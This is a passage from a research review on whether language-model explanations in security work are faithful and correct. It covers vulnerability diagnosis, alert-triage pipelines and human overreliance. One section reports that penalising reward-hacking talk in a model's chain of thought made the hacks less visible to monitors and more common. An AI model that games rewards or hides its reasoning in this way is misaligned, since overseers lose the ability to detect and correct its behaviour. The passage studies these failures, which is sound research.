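Suppose a tester inserts the comment "fix overflow later" into 100 functions, and the verdict changes for 20 of them. The explanation cites the comment in 15 of those 20 and in 5 of the other 80. The correlation between citing the comment and a changed verdict is 0.69. If the model cited the comment at random, the correlation would be around zero. The paper uses the same idea in training, rewarding a model for mentioning the insertion if and only if it changed the decision.

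This definition works poorly when reasons are redundant. If a tester inserts JavaScript into a PDF that already has the suspicious time zone, the verdict does not change, so an explanation that cites the JavaScript counts as unfaithful even though the JavaScript alone would have been enough to produce the verdict. Training on the measure may also teach a model to report little beyond the kinds of insertion used in training. Sun's experiments give some reason for this concern, since better scores on one faithfulness measure did not reliably carry over to others.

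### When training penalises what the model writes

Developers might try to improve a model by penalising bad reasons in its chain of thought. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains evidence of what can happen when a model's reasoning is penalised. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that a penalty for reward hacking (earning a good grade without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training.

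Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

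Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If hacks increased in line with the 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent.

In a comparable Google run, the grader no longer had access to the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This is still one small run, and almost two-thirds of the hacks remained visible at the end. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

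A company that trains a triage model on analysts' feedback could unintentionally create the same pressure. If analysts mark down every explanation of the form "benign because the program has a familiar name", the model can get better marks by no longer relying on the name, or by still relying on it but not mentioning it. Evaluators who read only the explanations cannot tell which the model has done.

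### Right verdict, wrong bug

Experiments with planted hints test faithfulness, but a developer who receives a vulnerability report more immediately needs to know whether it names the actual bug. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often such reports do.

The opening example is a C function that builds a text description of a network connection. One branch copies an address with `strncpy`, which takes a maximum number of characters to copy. This limit can protect the destination from overflowing, but it does not by itself stop the program from reading past the end of the source, which is the bug in this function. Further down, the function uses `sprintf`, which has a bad reputation among programmers because it writes formatted text without checking whether it fits.

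Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled the function vulnerable, so an accuracy test would count the answer as a success. However, its explanation blamed `sprintf` for writing without a bounds check, and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice" and a partial protection against overflow. A developer who followed this explanation would probably rewrite the `sprintf` line, leave the faulty copy in place and close the report.

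To find out how common this is, Lu and colleagues collected publicly catalogued flaws in real software and had GPT-5 diagnose the cause of each from the official description, the code change that fixed it and the developers' discussions. Two of the researchers independently worked out the causes of 100 randomly chosen flaws without seeing GPT-5's diagnoses, and agreed with it on all 100. Human reviewers also settled 14 cases where the evidence had seemed to conflict. Taking the code from before and after each fix gave 228 samples from these 114 flaws.

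Ten language models judged every sample under two prompts. The basic prompt supplied only the code and its context. The guided prompt also named a type of weakness and asked whether the code contained it. Each model had to return a verdict and a root cause, for a total of 4,560 answers.

GPT-5 compared each stated cause with the known one. It rejected answers that named a different variable, function or check as the cause, left out an essential causal link, or gave only a generic reason. The researchers checked 400 of these judgements by hand. GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the cases where it reported a mismatch and 1.5% of those where it reported a match.

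Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% with the guided one. If the judge's error rates were the same among correct verdicts as in the hand-checked sample, the corrected overall share would be about 29%, so the judge's mistakes would not explain the result.

Guessing explains some of the correct verdicts that came with wrong reasons. Half the samples were vulnerable, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and the ten models together were right on only 52.5% of their answers. Some of their correct verdicts must have been lucky guesses, which seldom come with the right cause. Under the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but gave the right cause for fewer than 10% of them. Stronger models also gave wrong reasons. Under the same prompt, Grok-4 did so for 39 of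 its 128 correct verdicts (30.5%).

The 30.3% may also understate the problem for confirmed bugs, because the correct verdicts include fixed code that a model rightly called safe, which had no bug left to misidentify. However, all ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Lu and colleagues also compared the answers for each pair of samples, one vulnerable and one fixed. Every model gave correct reasoning for both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. Even for null-pointer errors, a seemingly simple type of bug in which a program uses a memory address that was never set, more than half of the answers failed to match the known cause under either prompt.

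A further experiment used 100 small test programs. The researchers removed comments and names that gave the answer away, then renamed variables and added dead code without changing the flaw. They scored models with a stricter F1 that counts a "vulnerable" verdict as correct only if the reason is also right. With the basic prompt, the average score fell from about 53 to 27 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69 to 23. Reasons that matched the true cause had often depended on features of the code unrelated to that cause.

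The most common failures were mistakes in following the code and drawing conclusions from it. For instance, a model would collect everything that pointed to a flaw and ignore an existing check that prevented it. Models less often invented variables and function calls. An analyst who looks up each line an explanation cites will therefore often find that the line exists and does roughly what the explanation describes, even when the explanation draws the wrong conclusion from it or leaves out something relevant.

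These results measure whether explanations are factually correct, which is separate from whether they are faithful to the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have labelled the function vulnerable because of `sprintf`, in which case its explanation was faithful but wrong about the bug. The 30.3% is the share of correct verdicts whose explanations would point a developer to the wrong cause, not an estimate of how often models misreport their reasoning.

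### DAGVUL: making each step cite its grounds

Lu and colleagues attribute many failures to ordinary chains of thought, in which an unsupported step can go unnoticed. Their remedy, DAGVUL, trains a model to write its reasoning as a directed acyclic graph, in which each step is linked to the steps it relies on and no step can depend on itself, even indirectly.

The graph has three types of step. Source steps state literal facts from the code, such as the size of a buffer. Intermediate steps draw inferences, and each must name the kind of analysis it uses and cite earlier steps by number. Final steps conclude either that a flaw is real or that existing checks make the code safe. A step *v* may come next only if the model has already written everything it depends on:

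V(v₁, …, vₜ₋₁) = { v : pa(v) ⊆ {v₁, …, vₜ₋₁} and v ∉ {v₁, …, vₜ₋₁} }

pa(v) is the set of steps that *v* cites. In the earlier code sample, which copies 100 characters into a 50-character buffer, step 1 would record the buffer's size and step 2 the length of the text. Step 3 could then cite both and infer that the copy overflows. A model that had skipped step 1 could not properly write step 3, and a reader could see that the buffer's size was missing.

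In training, the model first learns the format from 8,157 worked graphs, which another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote with the known causes as a guide. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for producing a graph in which every path leads to a conclusion, and for reaching a conclusion that agrees with the known cause. A simple rule can check the paths, and DeepSeek-R1 judges whether the conclusion agrees.

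The researchers tested DAGVUL on 114 code samples from another collection. The table shows the stricter F1 score, in percent.

| Model and method | Basic prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked directly | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary chain of thought | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAGVUL | 71.0 | 77.5 |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, asked directly | 38.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, DAGVUL | 61.1 | 78.9 |
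| Claude Sonnet 4.5, best of four methods | 74.6 | 76.1 |

Two small models thus came close to a much larger one, and slightly overtook it with the guided prompt. With only 114 samples, a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance. With the basic prompt, 92% of the flaws that Qwen3-8B reported after DAGVUL training were real and correctly explained, but it found only 58% of the flaws. The same model trained on ordinary chains of thought found 86%, but raised many more false alarms. A team that fears missed vulnerabilities might prefer the second version.

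In an exploratory test, Lu and colleagues gave the basic prompt to two coding agents that can search the rest of a project for relevant code. Claude Code scored 78.5% and Codex scored 81.4%, both higher than either DAGVUL model. Some wrong reasons may therefore come more from missing context than from badly organised reasoning.

DAGVUL makes an explanation easier to check because a reader can trace each conclusion back to a line of code, but it does not guarantee that the graph is faithful. The rewards depend on the graph's shape and its conclusion, so a model could reach the conclusion first and then build a graph to support it. To test for this, someone would have to alter a step, as in Lanham's experiments, and see whether the conclusion changed. The graph may also be incomplete, since Qwen3-8B completed every path in 73% of its answers after training, up from 33% before.

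### What approval ratings leave untested

Other studies report much better explanations than Lu and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from how they measure quality.

*Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (Cohen, 2025) presents a tool that checks web pages for phishing and malware. The tool collects evidence from a page's code, behaviour and visible text, and a small language model inside the browser turns this evidence into a verdict and a list of reasons. On 100 malicious and 100 benign pages, the best local model was right 92% of the time. A security expert rated a sample of the explanations and judged 90% "correct and sufficient", 8% partly correct or vague, and about 2% wrong or partly invented. One partly invented explanation included the false claim that a page requested credit card details.

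"Sufficient" here means that the expert found the explanation detailed enough. The criteria were whether it named the right type of threat, mentioned the key evidence and would be clear to a reader with moderate technical knowledge. They did not cover what caused the model's decision. The reasons the tool gave for flagging a fake Facebook page included a long subdomain with several hyphens, a password field without proper security and a domain that did not match the page title. Any of these might have determined the result, or the model might have reacted to the web address alone. Cohen could have tested this by removing everything except the web address and running the model again.

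One expert's approval is also weak evidence of correctness. Cohen praises the Facebook explanation for identifying data theft and a hidden frame in the page, but neither appears in the list of reasons he prints. This may be an editing slip, but it also shows how easily a knowledgeable reader can credit an explanation with more than it contains.

In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) had four security trainers rate explanations from their tool, SAFE. The tool passes warnings from a conventional code scanner to GPT-4o, which explains the cause, consequences and remedy to the developer. The trainers rated 90% of the explanations good or very good for accuracy, and all of them at least good for being "faithful". Johnson and colleagues use "faithful" to mean free of invented information, which is closer to factual correctness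 than to faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

In their own review, however, Johnson and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's explanations implied a vulnerability even where the scanner had raised a false alarm. The prompt made this more likely by presenting each warning as a "detected vulnerability" and asking the model to explain it. An explanation can describe the code accurately and still justify a false warning. Johnson and colleagues suggest telling the model to validate each warning first, but GPT-4o might still accept many false alarms. When they tested it as a detector on a standard set of Java programs, it found every vulnerability, but only 59% of the programs it flagged had one.

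Comparing explanations with a known answer avoids relying on a reader's impression, but the choice of cases can still make the models look better than they are. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five models on system logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. The models had to write a "deliberation" before each verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored all five models' texts, including its own, from 1 to 5 by comparing them with a description of the real attack. The average scores were 3.79 for deciding whether an alert was a real attack, 4.64 for finding an attacker's moves to other machines, 4.42 for finding ways of keeping access and 4.23 for finding data theft.

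These scores cover only true positives, the attacks that a model correctly identified. Each model's average covers a different set of attacks, so a model that caught only the obvious ones could score well. The scoring was also fairly rough. Two of the researchers rated 30 explanations by hand and agreed only moderately, although their ratings were within one point of each other in 93% of cases.

The scores do not cover explanations of false alarms. This omission matters more, because there were so many false alarms. With the standard settings, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recognised all five attacks in one set of alerts, but each also flagged 18 of the 21 stretches of log that recorded only harmless activity. An analyst would have read more explanations of false alarms than of attacks.

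Anand and colleagues read the models' reasons for the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models had raised, and confirmed that the reasons were consistent with the logs. In 18 cases, the reasons relied heavily on names. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named "clear_logs" the most damning evidence, and GPT-5 mini inferred from a file called "login_keys_64bit.bat" that someone was capturing passwords or keystrokes. In 17 cases, the reasons cited a suspicious sequence of events. Four of the 19 were debatable because they involved actions that some teams would want to investigate, such as disabling integrity checks.

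The researchers conclude that models are too sensitive to unusual names. This is plausible, and it fits with how the models' reasoning got worse when Lu and colleagues renamed variables. But the evidence here is the models' own explanations, so it supports the conclusion only if those explanations are faithful. A direct test would be to rename "clear_logs" to something ordinary and check whether the models still raise an alarm.

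### Putting SHAP scores into words

A language model can also explain a decision that another program made. Feature attributions are hard to read for people who don't work with them, so several developers have used language models to translate them. Ali (2026), in *Design and Development of a Human-Centered Explainable Malware Classification System*, trained detectors on Windows programs, and the best detector was right 97% of the time. LIME and SHAP then identify the features that mattered most in classifying a file. A small language model uses these features and a prepared list of plain-language meanings for technical features to write separate explanations for analysts, managers and ordinary users.

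The resulting text is not a self-explanation, since the language model did not make the decision. It can be unfaithful because SHAP or LIME may misrepresent the detector, or because the language model may misrepresent the scores. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn of the second problem, citing Serafim and colleagues. The text can overinterpret the scores, omit some of them or add causes that they do not contain.

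The toy detector's scores for the 02:10 transfer were 0.3 for volume, 0.3 for destination and 0.2 for the hour. A language model might explain them by writing, "The server is sending a large volume of stolen files to an attacker's machine, at night to avoid notice." This explanation mentions all three features, but it adds a theft, an attacker and a motive for the hour that are not in the scores. A transfer to a new backup provider would get identical scores and could get the same explanation.

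Ali's prepared list could limit inventions of this kind, but it can also introduce incorrect explanations. Two of the most important features in his system were a program's compilation time and high entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look. High entropy can mean that a program hides malicious code, but compressed installers have it too. A list that links high entropy to hidden code favours the malicious interpretation before anyone has examined the file. The importance of compilation time could be an artefact of the training data, if the malware came from different years than the benign files. An explanation about a forged timestamp would then give a security meaning to that difference in years.

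Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend restrictive prompts, a fixed output format and a verification step. Verification is easier here than for a self-explanation because the text can be compared with the scores. A program can check that every feature in the text appears in the list, that its direction is right and that no high-scoring feature is missing. The sentence about the attacker's machine would pass all three checks. To catch it, the program would also have to reject any statement about intent or cause, which would leave little more than the original scores.

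## What happens when a language model's verdict closes an alert

An explanation can protect against a wrong verdict only if somebody reads it. When a language model's "benign" verdict closes an alert automatically, the explanation is archived with the alert, and people might never look at either again.

### The rule that closes an alert

Canale, whose malware classifier had learned to recognise compilers, also built a complete detection pipeline with a language model at the end. Conventional detectors first produce signals, such as a login from an unfamiliar device. A program then combines signals about the same person, machine or service into one alert with a risk score between 0 and 1. For each alert, the language model receives:

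- the person or machine concerned, the risk score and the rule behind the alert;
- up to 25 of the underlying events, in shortened form;
- context from company records, such as a person's role, usual working hours and whether they are on call.

The model returns a verdict ("malicious", "benign" or "needs review"), a confidence between 0 and 1, the identifiers of the events it relies on and a summary of at most two sentences. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert. Any other answer leaves the alert in the analysts' queue.

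For the 02:10 transfer, the model might return the verdict "benign", a confidence of 0.8, the transfer's identifier and the summary "Routine nightly backup to an external provider." The alert would then close whether the summary was right, wrong or empty, because the rule uses only the verdict and the confidence.

In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a model's reasons easier to audit by training it to give three to five short points instead of the usual 10 to 15 steps. This saves auditors time, but someone still has to choose to audit an alert after it has left the queue.

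### A third of the detected attacks lost

Canale tested the pipeline on a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure. The company has 200 employees, 343 devices and 35 log sources, which record about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to an outage. The correct verdict for every alert is therefore known.

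In the main triage experiment, the earlier stages detected 39 of 73 attacks and raised 114 alerts over a day and a half. In 59 of these alerts, the events shown to the model included at least one from an attack.

| Triage | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
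| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4, able to search for more evidence | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

The two models without search tools removed about 90% of the false positives. They also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that contained evidence of an attack. One attack can raise several alerts, so it disappears from the queue only if the model closes all of them. Gemini 4 did this for 31% of the detected attacks and Flash-Lite for 44%.

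Gemini 4 closed about 44 false positives during the test, but it also closed 21 alerts in which an attack was visible to it. A manager who looked only at the workload would see a great improvement. The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one, so in practice a much smaller share of closed alerts would concern attacks. The model could still miss the same share of attacks, however, because it judges each alert separately.

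The models that Anand and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake and flagged most of the harmless activity they were given. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Canale's prompt warns the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, with examples such as nightly backups. Canale used only one family of prompts, so the experiment cannot show how much this warning contributed.

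### Real evidence, wrong verdicts

Every event the Gemini models cited was in the alert, and on real attacks 56% of the events cited by Flash-Lite and 68% of those cited by Gemini 4 belonged to the attack. Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts. On attacks, 99% of the events it cited belonged to the attack, yet it closed 27% of the attack alerts. The error was in the conclusion, as in many of the vulnerability reports that Lu and colleagues examined.

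Canale did not measure whether the citations showed what the verdicts were based on. A model may close an alert about an engineer's emergency access and cite the access request when it relied only on the engineer's job title. An attacker's text can also end up in the model's stated reason.

The stated confidence was a weak safeguard too. Canale assessed it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 or 0:

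B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Flash-Lite scored 0.25, and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. The trained Qwen models gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because every example in their training data did. A rule that required a confidence of 0.9 would therefore have accepted all their answers.

### Limiting what the model may close

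Canale's recommended design restricts the model's authority before it sees an alert:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its isolated environment, go straight to analysts.
2. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 also go to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model judges the remaining alerts, and "benign" closes one only at a confidence of at least 0.9.

The risk score comes from a fixed formula. Each signal gets a weight *w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10), where *s* is the detector's score and *f* is how often the rule fires in a day. The weight then raises the current risk *r*:

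r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

A signal with a score of 0.8 from a rule that fires twice a day has a weight of 0.67. Two such signals in quick succession give a risk of 0.89, so the model is allowed to close the alert. A third raises the risk to 0.96, and the model can no longer close it. If the rule fired 30 times a day, each signal would have a weight of only 0.2. The design also passes part of the risk on to linked people, machines and services, so one attack tends to raise several alerts.

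Canale ran this design on three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks. The earlier stages found 127 of them, or 61%, with 17.8 false positives a day. Gemini 4 cut the false positives to 5.8 a day without losing any of the 127 attacks. However, 102 of those attacks would have reached analysts whatever the model answered, so only 25 depended on its verdicts.

The model still wrongly closed 109 of the 395 attack alerts it reviewed, or 28%, compared with 36% in the first experiment. Every attack was detected anyway because it had at least one other alert. The extra alerts made more work for analysts, who had to open 4.3 case files per detected attack, about twice as many as in a version that did not pass risk between linked entities.

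Twenty-five attacks are also too few to establish that a model is safe. After fixing the design, Canale generated three more periods. The pipeline kept 57% of the attacks in them, again at 5.8 false positives a day. This time Gemini 4 discarded four attacks that the earlier stages had detected. Canale attributed the perfect result to the first three simulations rather than to the pipeline.

The pipeline did far worse on attack types that Canale had not used when tuning its rules. In the first three periods it detected 14 of 81 such attacks (17%), compared with 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of familiar types. Gemini 4 changed neither figure. The pipeline missed most of the unfamiliar attacks before triage, so a better model or explanation could not recover them.

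Whether 25 of the attacks were detected depended on the choice of model. A Qwen model with one round of supervised training dismissed 15 of them. With a second round, it dismissed none but left 10.2 false positives a day.

After reinforcement learning, Canale's model closed more alerts about unfamiliar attacks in all six training runs, 43% to 86% compared with 36% before. The reward is a plausible cause. It gave +1 for closing a false positive, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to review and 0 for sending a false positive to review. If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2*p* for closing it and 0.5*p* for sending it to review, so closing has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.4. However, making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results, and Canale treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

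The simulation also overstates the pipeline's performance, because every log is complete and company records link every device to its owner. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which lack those links, Canale's pipelines detected the activity of hired attackers only once, even when allowed 100 false positives a day.

### Near-perfect scores on 135 alerts

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results with a benchmark called SIABENCH. The researchers divided recorded network traffic from two public datasets into pieces of about 10,000 packets and ran two standard intrusion detectors on them. The detectors produced 55 true alerts and 80 false ones. A language model received one alert and the matching piece of traffic, could examine the traffic with command-line tools, and had to say whether the alert was true or false.

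GPT-5 recognised 52 of the 55 attacks and all 80 false positives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 54 attacks and 73 false positives. The much smaller GPT-4o mini recognised 47 attacks but only 46 false positives. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports an even smaller test, in which a language-model agent judged all six synthetic alerts correctly.

SIABENCH and Canale's simulation used different models, which may explain part of the gap. The tasks also differ in ways that probably make SIABENCH easier.

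In SIABENCH, the model starts with the relevant traffic. The attacks include password guessing, floods of traffic and network scans, which often leave an obvious pattern in the packets. Many of the false positives come from recordings that contain only harmless traffic. In Canale's simulation, an attacker may use a stolen but valid login, and the traces may be spread across several systems. The model sees at most 25 events unless it can search for more. Canale also designed the harmless activity to look like an attack.

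The datasets may contain shortcuts as well. In one of them, CICIDS-2017, Jacobs and colleagues found that a detector could recognise attacks by how the dataset's creators had recorded them. The dataset has also been public for years, so a model may have been trained on descriptions of it. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 used either advantage, but SIABENCH scored only the alert verdicts, not the reasons for them.

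Only five of the 55 attacks came from CICIDS-2017, and GPT-5 found four of them. With so few cases, its true detection rate on such attacks could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

Jajodia and colleagues also gave the models 25 complete investigations, each with several questions about what an attacker had done. On average, GPT-5 correctly answered about 81% of the questions in an investigation. But it got every answer right in only five of the 25, so its success on the alerts did not extend to reconstructing whole attacks.

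### An investigator, a reviewer and a judge

SIABENCH supplies the evidence that an analyst would usually have to find. Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on finding evidence by replaying four days of recorded activity from a test network, including a staged attack. Each agent started with a single alert and could search the surrounding logs before deciding whether to close it. The sample had 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack.

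One study used GPT-4.1 to compare five common ways of organising an agent's work. All five closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of attack alerts. The simplest approach, which made at most three searches and then answered, missed the fewest attacks, and the most elaborate, in which the model wrote and answered questions to check its decision, missed the most.

The records of these investigations suggest several causes:

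- **Empty searches.** One approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. Some of these alerts may also have been harder to begin with.
- **Self-review.** When the model reviewed its own work, it usually made things worse. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones. The approach with checking questions corrected 25 and spoiled 132.
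- **Too little evidence before closing.** Four of the five approaches had found fewer records, on average, when they closed an alert than when they passed it to an analyst.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the work among three language-model agents. An investigator searches the logs and writes a verdict that cites its evidence. A reviewer checks the verdict and evidence for contradictions and gaps, without seeing the investigator's private reasoning. A judge makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches. To close an alert, the judge needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it.

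In one case, the investigator saw seven successful logins to one mail account within three minutes and concluded, with a confidence of 0.95, that someone was misusing the account. The reviewer pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no outside connections, which was consistent with a mail program reconnecting. The judge correctly closed the alert, even though the investigator's explanation sounded convincing and cited real events.

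AIDA closed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. Most of this extra work was justified, since attack alerts made up 18.0% of the sample and about 95% of the alerts AIDA sent to analysts were attacks.

The reviewer and judge do not seem to account for the drop in missed attacks. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, and each time it correctly stopped a false alarm. It never caught an attack that the investigator wanted to dismiss. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the investigator alone found 92.6%, the same share as the full team. The improvement probably came from the investigator's instructions and searches. AIDA made more than twice as many searches before closing an alert as before passing one on, and it never closed an attack alert without first finding some records.

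AIDA also had an easy mix of attacks, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy scan against a web server. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts about an attacker gaining administrator rights. One scan can raise a hundred alerts, so an analyst may still notice it if an agent closes 40 of them, but an attacker's later, more serious steps may raise only one or two. Tsegai and colleagues counted missed alerts rather than missed attacks, so their 3.1% is not directly comparable with Canale's figures.

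In a second recorded scenario, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts. The investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once, found only the original alert, and proposed closing it. The reviewer and the judge agreed because both relied on the same incomplete evidence.

### Checking the alerts that nobody reads

A SOC can look for such mistakes by having analysts recheck a sample of closed alerts. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system for a real company's SOC that includes these checks. The system's agent follows written instructions, which another language model revises using analysts' past decisions. The system accepts a set of instructions only if the agent catches every threat in 100 past alerts. If no version passes, every alert goes to a human.

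The agent's success on old alerts did not fully carry over to new ones. In tests on 150 later examples of each of four alert types, it again missed no threats in three types but found only 80.7% of threats in the fourth. The labels were the analysts' own decisions, so an attack that an analyst had wrongly dismissed would count as harmless.

In the full design, a missed threat found in a sample triggers a new round of revision. However, a small sample can easily include none of the rare mistakes. If analysts had rechecked a random 5% of the roughly 1,000 alerts that AIDA closed, they would have had about a 30% chance of seeing any of the seven missed attack alerts.

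Evidence from working SOCs remains scarce. Ndichu and colleagues found that only nine of the 87 main studies in their survey of alert screening used real SOC alerts or tested a system in operation.

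## How convincing explanations affect the people who read them

When a model does not close an alert, the alert goes to an analyst, who may see the model's verdict and explanation before any other evidence. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed considered overreliance on language models a greater risk than hallucinations (invented output). Several experiments have found that explanations increase overreliance, though mostly in people who were not analysts. Developers often offer explanations to reduce it, hoping that a reader who sees a bad reason will doubt the verdict.

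### Measuring overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, measure overreliance as the share of a model's wrong outputs that people accept:

overreliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

If a detector gives ten wrong verdicts and the analyst accepts eight, overreliance is 80%. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct verdict, is underreliance.

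Overall accuracy can hide a change in overreliance. Suppose a detector is right about 80 of 100 alerts. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 72 of the 80 correct verdicts and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so decides 82 alerts correctly. With explanations, the analyst accepts 76 correct verdicts and 14 wrong ones. Accuracy is still 82%, but overreliance has risen from 50% to 70%. If the four additional mistakes are attacks labelled benign, the organisation is worse off.

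Reported trust is a separate measure because it comes from a questionnaire. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. An analyst may distrust a tool and still accept its verdicts because the queue is long. Afroogh and colleagues criticise research on explanations for making users' trust its main goal.

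Even the rate of accepted errors needs a comparison. With two possible verdicts, someone who ignored the detector and tossed a coin would still agree with half of its mistakes. An analyst may also make the same mistake unaided. A useful experiment therefore compares how often people accept wrong outputs with and without an explanation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance more narrowly for sorting reports of AI incidents, as trusting the system without adequate checking. An analyst who investigated a wrong verdict for an hour and still agreed with it would count towards the rate of accepted errors, but probably not as a case of overreliance under that definition.

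Research on automation also distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that use code scanners. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as a warning that a harmless backup is data theft, and an error of omission by missing a problem that the tool did not flag. An experiment that contains only false alarms therefore provides little evidence about missed attacks.

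### Why an explanation might persuade

One proposed reason that explanations convince people is that they take an explanation as a sign of competence. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite earlier research in which the presence of an explanation increased trust regardless of its content. Another proposed reason is that the explanation matches what people already believe. An analyst who already associates large night-time transfers with theft will find an explanation that lists volume and hour convincing, and may not check whether the transfer was a backup.

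Vasconcelos and colleagues emphasise the effort of checking. They regard overreliance as a choice, though not necessarily a conscious one, in which people weigh the cost of working through a problem against the benefit of getting it right. In simplified form, a reader will check an output if

p · L > c,

where *p* is the reader's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss that catching the error would prevent, and *c* is the cost of checking.

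An explanation can change both sides of this inequality. It lowers *p*, making the reader less likely to check, if it makes the model seem competent or matches what the reader already believes. Directing the reader to something easy to verify lowers *c* and makes checking more likely. For the 02:10 transfer, a list of volume, hour and destination mainly lowers *p*, while a link to the backup schedule would lower *c*.

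### The explanations that experts would keep

*SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics* (Bhusal, Shin and colleagues, 2023) combined numerical tests of explanation methods with interviews of four security experts. One expert, with more than ten years' experience, looked at explanations from a detector that reads system logs. The detector learns which event normally follows the previous ten and flags sequences that continue unexpectedly.

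For one flagged sequence, three of seven methods gave the most weight to the first event, the routine receipt of a block of data. This surprised the expert, who said that this event was not important and that the top rank should go to an event recording the end of a process handling the block. The expert conceded that the answer might differ for other data, and wanted to know each method's confidence in its ranking.

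Another expert, who builds malware defences, compared explanations for a detector of malicious PDF files. This expert would use only methods that ranked the average position of images in the file first, followed by their maximum and minimum positions. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a related white-box method, did so. The expert would discard the rest, although one feature that SHAP ranked highly, a dot in the author field, seemed interesting as a possible new sign of malware.

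Both experts compared the explanations with their own knowledge of attacks, which tests whether the explanations are plausible. This test can exclude explanations that reveal a problem with the detector. For example, the detector that learns the normal order of log events could actually have relied on the receipt of a block, even though an expert looking for the fault would ignore that event.

In the PDF results, a method called Occlusion, which replaces features with baseline values and records how the output changes, ranked the time zone of the file's creation date first. Warnecke and colleagues had also found a time-zone feature among the most influential ones in a similar detector trained on the same collection. If the detector does rely on the time zone, Occlusion correctly identified it, but the expert's rule would discard that explanation. The two methods the expert preferred ranked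 the time zone only seventh, and neither included the number of JavaScript elements in its top ten.

In this case, the expert's preference partly matched the methods' faithfulness. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by how closely a method's scores tracked the drop in the detector's output when they changed the features. Integrated Gradients had the best average, at 0.777, far ahead of LIME at 0.217 and SHAP at 0.171. But Occlusion and DeepLIFT were about equally faithful, at 0.676 and 0.667, and the expert would have kept one and rejected the other.

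Bhusal and colleagues gave Occlusion their lowest overall rating and warned that numerical tests can favour methods that highlight irrelevant features. But a feature that is irrelevant to security may still have influenced the detector.

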